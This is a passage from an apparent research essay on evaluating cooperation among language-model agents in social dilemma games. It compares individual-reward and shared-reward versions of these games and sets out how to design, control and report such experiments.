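*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the conflict by keeping the scoring the same and changing what the prompt tells agents to care about. It uses new versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest in which language-model agents have to discover hidden rules, such as which pairs of tools clean which kind of waste. Groups of five play five trials on the same map.

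In one set of runs, every agent used GPT-6-Luna and had one of two roles. Group-minded agents were told in their prompt that they cared more about the group's total than about their own scores, while self-interested agents were told that they cared only about their own scores. The rest of the prompt was the same, and the game still scored each agent on the apples it ate. The runs covered every mix from zero to five group-minded agents.

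In both games, agents earned more when the whole team was group-minded than when the whole team was self-interested. In the harvest game, though, an agent earned more by being self-interested, whatever roles the other four had. In the cleaning game, a self-interested agent did best among four group-minded ones. But a group-minded agent among four self-interested ones earned more than the members of a wholly self-interested team, because apples grow only if someone cleans.

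The wholly group-minded and wholly self-interested teams are nearly a matched pair, since they have the same maps, rules and scoring. But the gap between them could overstate the effect of motives, because the group-minded role also mentions spending time on "work that helps everyone", which is a strong hint to clean the river. The gap could also understate the effect, because each agent saw only its own score and didn't know the others' roles, so a group-minded agent couldn't count on the others to hold back. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because there were only three episodes per mix and a single model.

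In the main experiment, eight models played in teams of five identical agents, and each agent was told that only its own apples counted. There was no group-minded condition. Every team stripped the orchard bare before each harvest trial ended, even though the prompt had explained that a patch eaten bare never grows back during a trial. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard alive the longest and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models.

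Guo, Fang and colleagues looked for the reasons in notes the agents wrote for themselves. From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that saving apples wouldn't benefit them because the others would eat them. This argument would fail if the agents shared a reward, since an apple would be worth the same whoever ate it.

Other mistakes could have either cause. Apples of each colour are worth the most at one stage of ripeness, and the models other than Claude ate 38–55% of their apples before that stage, even though most had information on about as many of the reward values as Claude did. They may have planned badly, or they may have eaten early because a rival would otherwise have taken the apple. A run with shared rewards would help distinguish between these explanations.

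In the cleaning game, fewer agents did the cleaning over time in nearly every team. This can be a sensible division of labour, and total cleaning stayed high in the Claude and Gemma 4 teams. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and two other models cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which looks more like free-riding. One GPT-6-Luna agent noted with approval that it had eaten 39 apples without cleaning. But the decline could be partly a mistake, because agents who see only their own apples may not realise how much those apples depended on cleaning.

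An agent's restraint also depended on its partners. When one Claude agent joined four different models in the cleaning game, it kept cleaning even though this lowered its own score, and the group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. In the harvest game, it gave up on leaving apples to regrow, writing, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." A motive gap measured in a team of identical agents may therefore be quite different in a mixed group.

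### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Two studies from 2025 report that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less than ordinary ones. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared the two kinds in several economic games. In their public goods game, four players each start with 100 points and either keep them all or contribute them all. The game doubles the contributions and splits them equally, so each contribution leaves the contributor 50 points worse off and every other player 50 points better off. In the dictator game, a player decides how many of 100 points to give to someone who has none.

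| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Share given in the dictator game | Contributed in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 99% → 93% |

Reasoning also had this effect within a single model. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% when it had to write out fifteen steps first. In ten-round games, groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points and groups of four o1 agents gained 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

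*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game. Seven agents played 15 rounds and could each contribute up to 20 tokens per round. Each contributed token became 1.6 tokens for the contributor's group to split. Every round, agents could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't. A punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

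| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 or less | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
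| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

All the reasoning models (the last five rows) contributed less than all the ordinary ones. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, so reasoning doesn't always reduce contributions. (The high-effort setting and o1-preview each had only one run.)

Contributions are also a poor guide to welfare in this game. Since each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, the high-effort o3-mini agents should have averaged about 47.5 tokens a round. They averaged 37, which is less than they would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishments probably account for the difference, because each one destroys four tokens.

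#### What a shared reward would add

These reasoning models contributed less in these games, and no control version is needed to conclude that. Li and Shirado also suggest that reasoning does not contribute to "social intelligence", which they define as an ability to make decisions that lead to good outcomes through interaction with others. Low contributions can't establish this claim about skill, because the prompts in both studies awarded points to each player individually and never said what the players should aim for. If a model assumes it should maximise its own points, contributing nothing is the correct choice in the one-round game.

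When GPT-4o broke the decision into steps, it sometimes added a selfish goal of its own. In Li and Shirado's example, the last of its five steps was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. They also acknowledge that language models can suggest cooperating when a prompt specifies prosocial preferences.

In a control version of the game that paid every player the group's average, a contribution would raise everyone's payoff by 25 points, whatever the others did. If o1 contributed every time, it would clearly be able to find the best outcome for the group, so its 20% in the original game would reflect its goals or what it expected from others. If it still kept its points, it would be misreading the game or ignoring the stated reward.

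In the dictator game, o1 gave away 42 of its 100 points on average, although giving created no extra value and the other player could give nothing back. A purely selfish player would have given nothing. Yet o1 contributed only 20% of the time in the public goods game, where contributing doubled the points. Pure selfishness wouldn't explain both results, but o1 may have expected the other players to keep their points. A shared reward would remove that reason not to contribute, because no player could end up with less than the others.

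High contributions also need checking, as they did in Andreoni's experiments with people, because they may come from confusion rather than generosity. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify agents' reasons for their choices. In the groups that became more cooperative, 92% of the explanations for contributions appealed to cooperation, compared with 28% in the groups that stopped cooperating. But 85% of the cooperative groups' explanations also mentioned maximising payoffs. One Llama agent reasoned that contributing all its tokens would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own. If all seven agents are in one group, a contributor gets back only 0.23 of each token, so contributing lowers its earnings unless the others reward it, which the agent also hoped for. Some of the apparent goodwill of ordinary models could therefore be an arithmetic mistake. A shared-reward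 version alone wouldn't reveal this, because contributing is the right choice there for both generous and confused agents.

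## Does the shared-reward version test the same skills?

The most serious objection to the method is that a shared reward removes the need for some skills along with the incentive to be selfish. When players' interests conflict, they need skill to make promises that others will believe, protect themselves from cheats and agree on who gets what. These tasks mostly disappear when everyone receives the same payoff. Agents that lack these skills can therefore do well in the control version and badly in the original game, and an evaluator who attributes the motive gap to selfishness will misjudge them.

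### Skills that a shared reward makes unnecessary

Suppose a driver is waiting for another car to leave a parking space and is blocking the cars behind her. Dafoe and colleagues point out that she would let them pass if she could be sure that none of them would take the space. The other drivers need a way to promise this credibly. If all the drivers shared one payoff, they wouldn't care who got the space, and nobody would need to promise anything.

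The prisoner's dilemma works the same way. If Row can commit to cooperating if and only if Column does, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both cooperate. In the control version, cooperation is already the best choice, so being able to commit this way adds nothing.

Agents also need to deter exploitation. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner always cooperates earns 50 points by always defecting and only 30 by always cooperating. Suppose the partner instead plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Constant defection now earns 14 points (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine), while constant cooperation still earns 30. But in the control version, two players who always cooperate get the same score as two who use tit-for-tat, so the score doesn't show which pair could deter exploitation.

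Detecting cheating also matters less in the shared-reward version. Suppose five fishers agree to catch 10 tons each from a full lake of 100 tons, and one secretly takes 14. The others expect 50 tons to remain but find 46, so an attentive agent can work out that somebody cheated. If the reward were pooled, no fisher would benefit from cheating. Checking the stock could still reveal an honest mistake, but nobody would have a reason to hide it.

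The shared-reward version removes bargaining over a division. Suppose Ann and Ben can split $12 if they agree on how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. Ben can receive at most $6. They may have different ideas of fairness. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $6 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could get, which means $8 for Ann and $4 for Ben. If Ann insists on $8 and Ben on $6, they get nothing.

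*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses these two solutions to show how one side can see exploitation where the other sees fairness, even when everyone knows all the payoffs. With a pooled reward, every split of the $12 is worth the same to both players, so they have no reason to disagree about it. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) likewise finds that such disagreement doesn't arise in purely cooperative games but is an important obstacle in asymmetric bargaining.

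Conflict also makes messages harder to trust. If two agents compete for an hour of computing time, each has a reason to exaggerate how urgent its job is. The listener has to judge whether the claim is honest or look for a signal that is hard to fake, as employers do when they treat a good grade in a difficult course as evidence of ability. Under a shared reward, an agent that exaggerated would lower its own payoff, so its partner only has to allow for honest errors.

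Agents may also have to decide what to reveal. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) put language-model agents in a simulated house, where each had private information and could send only a few messages. Some tasks had only a shared goal, and others added a private goal for each agent. In most failures with only a shared goal, a useful fact never reached the right partner. With private goals, agents also had to decide whether to share a fact at all, and some announced their private goals immediately, which made it easy for partners to block them. Still, four of the seven models did slightly better with private goals on the harder tasks.

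### Punishment and monitoring

Some actions have no use in a control version. In the public goods game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, a punishment costs the punisher one token and the target three, which can be worthwhile if it stops a free-rider. If the seven agents shared the average payoff, each punishment would cost every one of them 4/7 of a token. It would also not be needed as a deterrent, because agents would no longer gain by free-riding. Paying to inspect another agent's behaviour is equally wasteful if nobody gains by cheating.

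Dafoe and colleagues make a related distinction between conventions and norms. Conventions are patterns of expected behaviour, such as driving on one side of the road, and they are enough when interests coincide. When interests conflict, groups can reinforce these patterns with rewards and sanctions, which turns them into norms. A control version tests whether agents can form a convention, but not whether they can enforce a norm. Agents that score well on it may still lose a lot of welfare in the original game by punishing too often or choosing the wrong targets.

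### When the best team plan leaves someone worse off

The plan that maximises the group's total may require some agents to work for nothing. Suppose that six agents share an orchard and have three options (the numbers are invented):

| Plan | Total apples | What each agent gets under individual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two always clean, four always pick | 60 | Cleaners 0, pickers 15 |
| Everyone takes turns | 48 | 8 |
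| Nobody cleans | 12 | 2 |

With a pooled reward, the agents should choose permanent roles, which gives a mean of 10. Radke and colleagues' agents settled into roles like these in Clean Up when they fully shared their rewards. With individual rewards, a permanent cleaner would get less than if nobody cleaned, so a self-interested agent would refuse the role. If the pickers can't transfer reward to the cleaners, the best plan that everyone would accept is to take turns.

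If nobody cleans in the original game, the motive gap is 8 apples per agent. Better negotiation could recover 6 of them. The other 2 can be recovered only if the pickers can compensate the cleaners or someone is willing to clean for nothing.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested a game in which agents can pay each other for help. Two agents, Red and Blue, cross a small board, and each move uses up a chip of the matching colour. Reaching the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and an agent that doesn't reach it gets nothing. On the "asymmetric" boards, Red can finish alone with 70 points, but Blue gets 0 unless it receives some of Red's chips.

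Suppose Blue needs help with one move. If Red pays for it, Red ends with 65 points and Blue with 75. Their total of 140 is the best possible, so agents with a pooled reward should do this without discussion. With individual rewards, Red loses 5 points by helping. For both to gain, Blue has to pay for more of Red's moves than Red pays for Blue's. If Blue paid for two of Red's moves, Red would get 75 and Blue 65, but the agents would first have to find Red a route that used Blue's chips.

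Wyse and colleagues paired each of six models with a copy of itself. Without binding contracts, no model left both agents better off than they would have been alone on any asymmetric board. The total score can be high despite this failure. Pairs of LLaMA Maverick agents averaged 97% of the best possible total across all types of board, so Blue must usually have reached the goal. A matched pair of games could therefore show almost no motive gap for this model, even though Red gained nothing by helping.

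### When the motive gap is enough

The objection matters most for agents that want to cooperate but can't secure an agreement. Suppose one group of fishers is selfish and never tries to limit its catch. The members of a second group want to save the lake, and each would accept a quota if the rest did, but they can't agree on the quotas or find a way to check them. If both groups catch 130 tons per agent with a pooled reward and 40 with individual rewards, both have a motive gap of 90 tons. But the selfish group needs different incentives, while the willing group might only need to negotiate better.

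The willing group's problem doesn't count as poor coordination skill either, because that term covers only agents who want the same outcome. But it would lower the group's score on Sourbut and colleagues' measure of collective capability, which includes the ability to overcome differences in preferences.

A defender of the method can reply that the motive gap measures the total effect of restoring the conflict, however it arises. The conflict did cause the willing group's loss, because without it nobody would have needed quotas or inspections. For some decisions, the total effect is all an evaluator needs to know. A company that owns all the fishing agents can choose to pool their rewards, and the gap estimates how much it would gain. The gap also helps predict how much worse the same agents would do if they switched from working as a team to working for separate clients under the same rules.

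If the conflict can't be removed, for example because the agents have to serve different clients, their designers can try to make them more willing to cooperate, train them to negotiate, or give them a way to enforce agreements. The gap between results in the original and shared-reward versions doesn't show which of these would work. It is also a poor basis for predicting how more capable models will behave, because they may negotiate better without being any less selfish.

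### Adding binding contracts or a mediator

Experimenters can narrow down the explanation by adding further conditions to the original game while keeping the individual rewards. One option is to let agents bind themselves to an agreement. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of supporting cooperation, including these two:

- **Mediator:** a program that makes the decision for any player who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance.
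- **Contract:** an agreement that players will pay one another certain amounts depending on what they do.

A mediator or a contract can solve the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 5. The mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If Column delegates, Row then gets 3 by delegating too, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating without the mediator. If Column doesn't delegate, Row does at least as well by delegating as by acting alone. A contract could instead require anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 3. A player would then get 3 by cooperating, whatever the other player does, but only 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector.

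The agents had to design these arrangements themselves. Each proposed a mediator or contract, then all voted on the proposals and played the game with the winning one. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in every combination, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each agent to maximise its own points. They also repeated the game with the same partners for an unknown number of rounds.

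The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

| Game | Played once | Repeated | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 83% | 84% |
| Public goods game | 3% | 33% | 47% | 88% |
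| Traveller's dilemma | 6% | 36% | 67% | 71% |
| Trust game | 9% | 89% | 81% | 78% |
| Average | 7% | 59% | 70% | 80% |

Most of these models seem to have defected because it gave them a higher payoff. When cooperating gave the higher payoff, they usually managed to cooperate, and they mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs. The results therefore show that most of the models could recognise a cooperative outcome and reach it, but they are not evidence of kindness. GPT-4o was an exception, scoring only 24% under mediators. It sometimes recognised that delegating was best and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

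Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. Cooperation rose to 99–100% of the possible gain with repetition, mediators or contracts, and fell to 2% without them.

*CoopEval* has no shared-reward version, but adding a condition with enforceable contracts to a matched pair would show how much of the motive gap comes from the lack of binding agreements. In the earlier invented example, the fishers caught 90 tons each with a pooled reward and 40 with individual rewards. Suppose they caught 80 with individual rewards and enforceable quotas. Then 40 of the 50 tons in the gap were lost because the agents couldn't make binding agreements. The other 10 could reflect poor bargaining, badly written agreements or a team plan too unfair for everyone to accept. If the catch stayed at 40, enforcement alone wasn't enough, and the negotiations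 could show whether the agents tried to reach a deal.

The binding contracts in Wyse and colleagues' board game produced this kind of split. When agents could only make promises, they failed to make 32% of promised payments. The rate varied from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, although some agents may have run out of chips. Software-enforced contracts let agents rely on their agreements and raised the average total from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the asymmetric boards, they raised Blue's reward by 68% but brought Red no significant gain, as Red still couldn't negotiate a good agreement.

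A contract condition can also fail because contracts are difficult to use. In one version, Wyse and colleagues left the agreement in ordinary language and had another model decide at each move whether it applied. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal in 46% of games, compared with 61% without any contract and 79% with one in a structured format. Agents with ordinary-language contracts often refused further trades they needed, because they thought the contract was enough. An experimenter who had tried only this version would have wrongly concluded that binding agreements don't help.

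The stag hunt in *CoopEval* helps check for this problem because cooperation is already an equilibrium in that game. Contracts barely changed the scores of GPT-4o (from 3.3 to 3.5 out of 5) and Qwen3-30B (3.6 to 3.5), while repetition raised them to 4.4 and 4.9. The contracts probably confused these models, so their low scores with contracts in other games are weak evidence that they are unwilling to cooperate.

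Even capable agents may fail to use a good mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium with their mediators and contracts, but everyone rejecting the contract and defecting is still an equilibrium. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) prove a stronger result for games in which agents observe everything. If the agents can choose from a sufficiently rich set of contracts, every equilibrium that doesn't depend on empty threats gives the best possible group welfare. The rules for forming a contract therefore affect what an experimenter can infer from a failure.

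### Replacing the partners with programs

Another way to separate motives from skill is to test one agent at a time with scripted partners. A partner that always cooperates removes the need for promises or deterrence, and a partner that retaliates makes exploitation unprofitable. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose length the agent doesn't know, the results would suggest the following:

| With a partner that always cooperates | With a partner that plays tit-for-tat | Likely explanation |
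|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | Agent cooperates | It is willing to cooperate. If it fails with other agents, it may distrust them or be unable to reach an agreement. |
| Agent defects | Agent cooperates | It is self-interested but understands the incentives. Partners that retaliate can keep it cooperating. |
| Agent defects | Agent defects | It misunderstands the game, can't plan ahead or, like the spiteful players in some human experiments, wants to finish ahead. |

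Pairing the agent with a partner that always defects tests whether the agent can protect itself. An agent that keeps cooperating with this partner is easy to exploit, even if it does well in the control version.

Scripted partners could also help explain the harvest results in *OpenSocialJax*, where Claude agents decided that saving apples was pointless because others would eat them. If an agent still stripped the orchard when four scripted partners reliably left apples to regrow, distrust alone wouldn't explain its behavior.

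In another part of *CoopEval*, agents changed partners every round and could see each new partner's record. They achieved only 32% of the possible gain, and 23% when they could also see the records of their partners' earlier partners. The agents defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They were apparently better at punishing defection than at rewarding cooperation, which gives others little reason to build a good reputation.

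Programs are predictable, but they can't negotiate, and agents may treat them differently from other agents. Houser and Kurzban's students, for example, gave less to computer partners. It therefore helps to test agents with more varied partners as well. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) adapts Melting Pot's tests with unfamiliar partners to language-model agents, to see whether they can keep cooperating with different kinds of partner.

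### Checking that agents understand the payoffs

Before attributing a low score to motives, an experimenter should check that the agents understand the game. In the fishery, the experimenter could ask them how many fish will be left next month if everyone takes 12 tons, and which catch would earn an agent the most over the year. If the agents can't answer, their low score in the original game is poor evidence of selfishness. If they answer correctly and still empty the lake, confusion about the rules is a less likely explanation.

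However, agents can answer questions correctly and still fail to use what they know. At the end of each task in the simulated house, Juneja and colleagues asked the agents what their partners knew. On the harder half of the tasks, the models passed these questions in an average of 45% of runs but completed the tasks in only 3–8%. Gemini-Pro had one of the largest gaps, passing the questions in 63% of runs and completing the tasks in 7%. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because completing a task takes many correct steps, and the task generator worked mostly from examples that leading models had already failed. Still, passing a quiz about the payoffs doesn't show that agents can act on them.

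A better check is to have the agents play a version that requires the same basic actions but leaves out the social difficulty. Juneja and colleagues gave every agent all the private information and kept only the tasks that agents could then complete. Without this step, 51% of the tasks were physically unsolvable even with full information. Wyse and colleagues included boards on which both agents could reach the goal without help. An agent that fails on these boards can't follow the rules or plan a route, so its failures on the other boards are weak evidence about how it bargains.

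## How should a matched pair be built, run and reported?

Once agents have shown that they understand a game, the experimenter needs two versions of it that differ only in their payoffs. The example in this section, including its results, is invented. Five copies of a language model share the lake that Piatti and colleagues designed, but for nine months instead of twelve. Each agent can ask for up to 25 tons a month. If the total requests exceed the stock, the software scales them down proportionally. The best plan is for each agent to catch 10 tons a month for eight months and 20 tons in the last month, so W* is 100 tons per agent.

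### What to keep the same

| Keep the same | In the lake experiment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and actions | Same starting stock, growth and 25-ton limit | A different limit could change the best plan |
| Horizon | The prompt states that there are nine months | Agents can empty the lake at no cost only if they know which month is the last |
| Communication | One message per agent after each harvest | Extra messages could make it easier to agree |
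| Partners | Five copies of the same model | Unfamiliar partners may have different habits |
| Prompt | Same layout and nearly the same length | Extra text could distract agents or give them hints |
| Compute | Same limit on reasoning text | More reasoning can change how much a model cooperates |

If the experimenter also runs a single controller, it should get the five agents' reasoning limits combined.

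Changing the reward can easily change what agents observe by accident. An agent rewarded with the mean catch of its group of five can calculate the total catch, but an agent that sees only its own catch can't. The experimenter can remove this difference by showing every agent a list of all five catches in both versions. The list should call them catches, not scores, because agents can treat individual scores as a rival goal.

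The two prompts then need to differ in only one sentence. In the original game it reads "Your score is the number of tons you catch", and in the control version "Your score is the average number of tons caught per agent." Both prompts tell the agent to maximise its score.

Neither prompt should contain help that the other lacks. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports that the GovSim prompt about what would happen if everyone acted alike also stated the largest catch the lake can sustain. If only the control prompt included this figure, the control agents wouldn't have to do the most important calculation in the task.

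### Sum or mean

The mean is the better choice for language models, because they can respond to the size of a reward even when that size doesn't affect which action is best. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models in 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, multiplying the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, and the effect depended on the language of the prompt. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative.

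If the lake agents are scored on the sum, they would see scores about five times as large as in the original game, and the larger numbers could change how much they catch. The experimenter can test for this by rerunning the original game with fish counted in units of 200 kilograms, which multiplies every score by five. Either way, the experimenter should score both versions in tons per agent.

### Crossing the payoff rule with the stated goal

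A control version might change both how the software calculates an agent's score and what the prompt tells the agent to aim for. If catches then rise, either change could be responsible. Running all four combinations of scoring and prompt would show the effect of each. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) uses a similar design to separate the effect of giving agents a persona from the effect of showing them the payoffs.

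| Agent's score | Stated goal | Tons per agent (invented) | What the condition is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own catch | Maximise own score | 60 | Original game (W_mixed) |
| Own catch | Maximise group total | 75 | Tests whether an instruction can overcome individual scores |
| Group mean | Maximise own score | 80 | Control version (W_shared) |
| Group mean | Maximise group total | 82 | Tests whether naming the group adds anything when the scores are already shared |

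The motive gap is 80 − 60 = 20 tons. These two conditions give the fairest comparison because they have the same stated goal and differ only in the payoff rule.

Telling agents to maximise the group total raises the catch by 15 tons even when they keep their individual scores. If this result held up, a developer who couldn't change the agents' payoffs could recover much of the loss by changing the prompt. Yadav and colleagues also combined a group goal with individual scores, but their prompt told agents to "cooperate with the other agents" as well, so it mixed a goal with advice on how to reach it.

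When the score is the group mean, maximising one's own score and maximising the group total are the same goal. An agent that understands this should behave the same way under either instruction. The invented scores are close, at 80 with the own-score goal and 82 with the group goal. A much higher score with the group goal would suggest that agents hadn't noticed that their scores depended on everyone's catch, or that they were responding to the word "group". The score of 80 would then underestimate what they could do with a common interest.

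For reinforcement-learning agents, the design usually reduces to the original game and the control version.

### Is the control version too easy?

If almost every group catches 100 tons in the control version, the experiment can still measure the motive gap, but it can't distinguish groups by coordination skill. The lake may have this problem because the answer is easy to guess from its numbers. Half of the stock is 50 tons, or 10 tons for each of the five agents.

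*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) warns of the same problem in a game about preventing a climate disaster. Six players each contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round for ten rounds, and they risk losing their savings if the total falls short of 120. An equal split is 2 units per player per round, which is also the middle option. An agent that divides the target equally therefore looks cooperative even if it ignores what the others do.

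The experimenter can make the calculation less obvious in both versions of the lake. If the remaining fish grew by 60% a month instead of doubling, the best plan would be to leave 62.5 tons and catch 7.5 each until the last month, and W* would be 80 tons. It also helps to run a simple program that always catches a tenth of the stock. If the program does as well as the language model, the task provides little evidence that the model can coordinate.

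Agents may also coordinate by picking whichever option stands out. In a game from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), two models had to choose the same option without communicating. Random choices would match 50% of the time, but theirs matched 85% of the time. Shuffling the names and order of the options separately for each agent would show how much of this success depended on the labels.

### Looking for bad equilibria

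For a small game, a program can test every combination of a few simple plans and check whether any agent could do better by changing its plan alone. In the lake game, both versions share one bad equilibrium. If all five agents ask for 25 tons in the first month, they empty the lake and get 20 tons each. An agent that asked for less would only get a smaller share under individual rewards, and it wouldn't raise a shared reward, because the other four together would still ask for all 100 tons.

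A group with no conflict of interest could therefore still score only 20, although agents that can talk should be able to avoid this. Equilibria that exist only in the control version are a more serious problem. In the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 7, for example, pooling forces the players to take different roles. Such equilibria can lower W_shared for reasons unrelated to the original game, and the motive gap then understates the effect of the conflict.

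### Does the wording signal teamwork?

Small changes in wording can have larger effects than the motive gap the experimenter wants to measure. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, described the same persona to agents in different formats before a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time with one format and 23% with another. Changing how the prompt framed the game shifted cooperation by up to 19 percentage points. When GPT-5.2 played against fixed programs, the persona format shifted cooperation by 27 points on average instead of 75, so testing a prompt on one agent at a time can miss most of the effect.

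Wording also affects behavior when the reward is shared. Hayler and colleagues changed Alice's signals in the cat-and-dog game from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light", without changing the payoffs. GPT models became more likely to remove the wall, while Qwen3-14B became less likely to. Showing the payoffs as numbers can also make agents more self-interested. Across 14 models in *GT-HarmBench*, it lowered the share of choices that were best for the group by 10.6 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game. Both versions of a matched pair should therefore show the numbers, or neither should.

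In the lake experiment, the experimenter could write six versions of the instructions and use each equally often in the original game and the control. Words such as "team", "partner" and "cooperate" should appear in both or in neither. The experimenter could also test the effect of wording by adding "You all belong to one fishing crew" to the original game without changing the scores. If catches rise from 60 to 80 tons, the wording alone can produce an effect as large as the motive gap.

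### Testing the method on known answers

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that includes tests with known answers, one of which compares two samples from the same model and should show no difference. For the lake, this means doing two sets of runs of the original game and treating one set as the control. A clear gap between them would suggest an error in the procedure.

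The experimenter should also test the method on a known gap. Programs that request 25 tons under individual rewards and follow the best plan under a shared reward should score 20 and 100 respectively, so if the analysis doesn't give a motive gap of 80, the scoring code is wrong.

### Playing with copies and with strangers

In self-play, agents train or play with copies of themselves. In cross-play, they play with agents from other training runs or with different models. Agents can do very well in self-play by relying on conventions that other agents don't share. In an example from *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), self-play teaches robot drivers to avoid each other by all swerving left or all swerving right. Either rule works among robots that trained together, but robots from separate training runs crash half the time.

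*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pick a lever without communicating. They get 1 point if they both pick the same one of nine identical levers, 0.9 if they both pick the tenth, and nothing if they pick different levers. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Agents from separate training runs usually pick different levers. They match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Strangers should both pick the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

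Their training method, Other-Play, randomly relabels the game for each agent. The nine identical levers keep changing places, so an agent and its partner can't settle on one of them, but they can still recognise the tenth lever by its payoff. In Hanabi, the method shuffles the colours of the cards. The table shows average scores out of 25.

| Training method | With training partners | With separately trained agents |
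|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With Other-Play and the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the extra task, agents predict which of their cards are playable. All these agents shared a reward, so conflicting interests can't explain the low score of 2.52. An experimenter who tested the standard agents only with their training partners would conclude that their coordination skill was nearly perfect.

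More recently, Chirra and colleagues trained a Hanabi network by self-play while also rewarding it for choosing the same actions as a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote after reading a description of human conventions. The network scored 24.3 with its training partners, 24.1 with separately trained networks and 22.0 with a bot that follows the human conventions. Agents can therefore work well with unfamiliar partners without losing much performance with familiar ones.

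Both versions of a matched pair need the same kind of partner. Suppose the lake experimenter tests five models in groups of copies of a single model and in mixed groups with one agent from each model. The results for copies are averages over the five models.

| Tons per agent (invented) | Individual reward | Shared reward | Motive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of copies | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Mixed groups | 50 | 66 | 16 |

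Comparing copies that share a reward to mixed groups with individual rewards would give a gap of 30 tons, but almost half of it would come from the change of partners.

Cross-play can also overstate how well agents coordinate with strangers. Agents from the same model may make compatible choices just because they received identical instructions. Chirra and colleagues therefore gave each run a differently worded prompt.

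### Sampling error

Suppose that W_shared is 80 tons and W_mixed is 60, each with a standard error of 5. (The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from having a limited number of runs.) Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for comparing two such scores. If the two sets of runs are independent:

- Standard error of the motive gap = √(5² + 5²) = 7.1
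- 95% interval = 20 ± 1.96 × 7.1, or about 6 to 34 tons

The conflict probably reduced each agent's catch, but the reduction could have been anywhere from 6% to 34% of the best possible catch. An experiment of this size has about an 80% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero if the true gap is 20 tons, but only about a 30% chance if it is 10 tons. An interval that includes zero is therefore weak evidence that there is no gap. To claim that the gap is negligible, the experimenter should decide beforehand what counts as negligible, such as 5 tons either way, and then show that the whole interval lies within that range.

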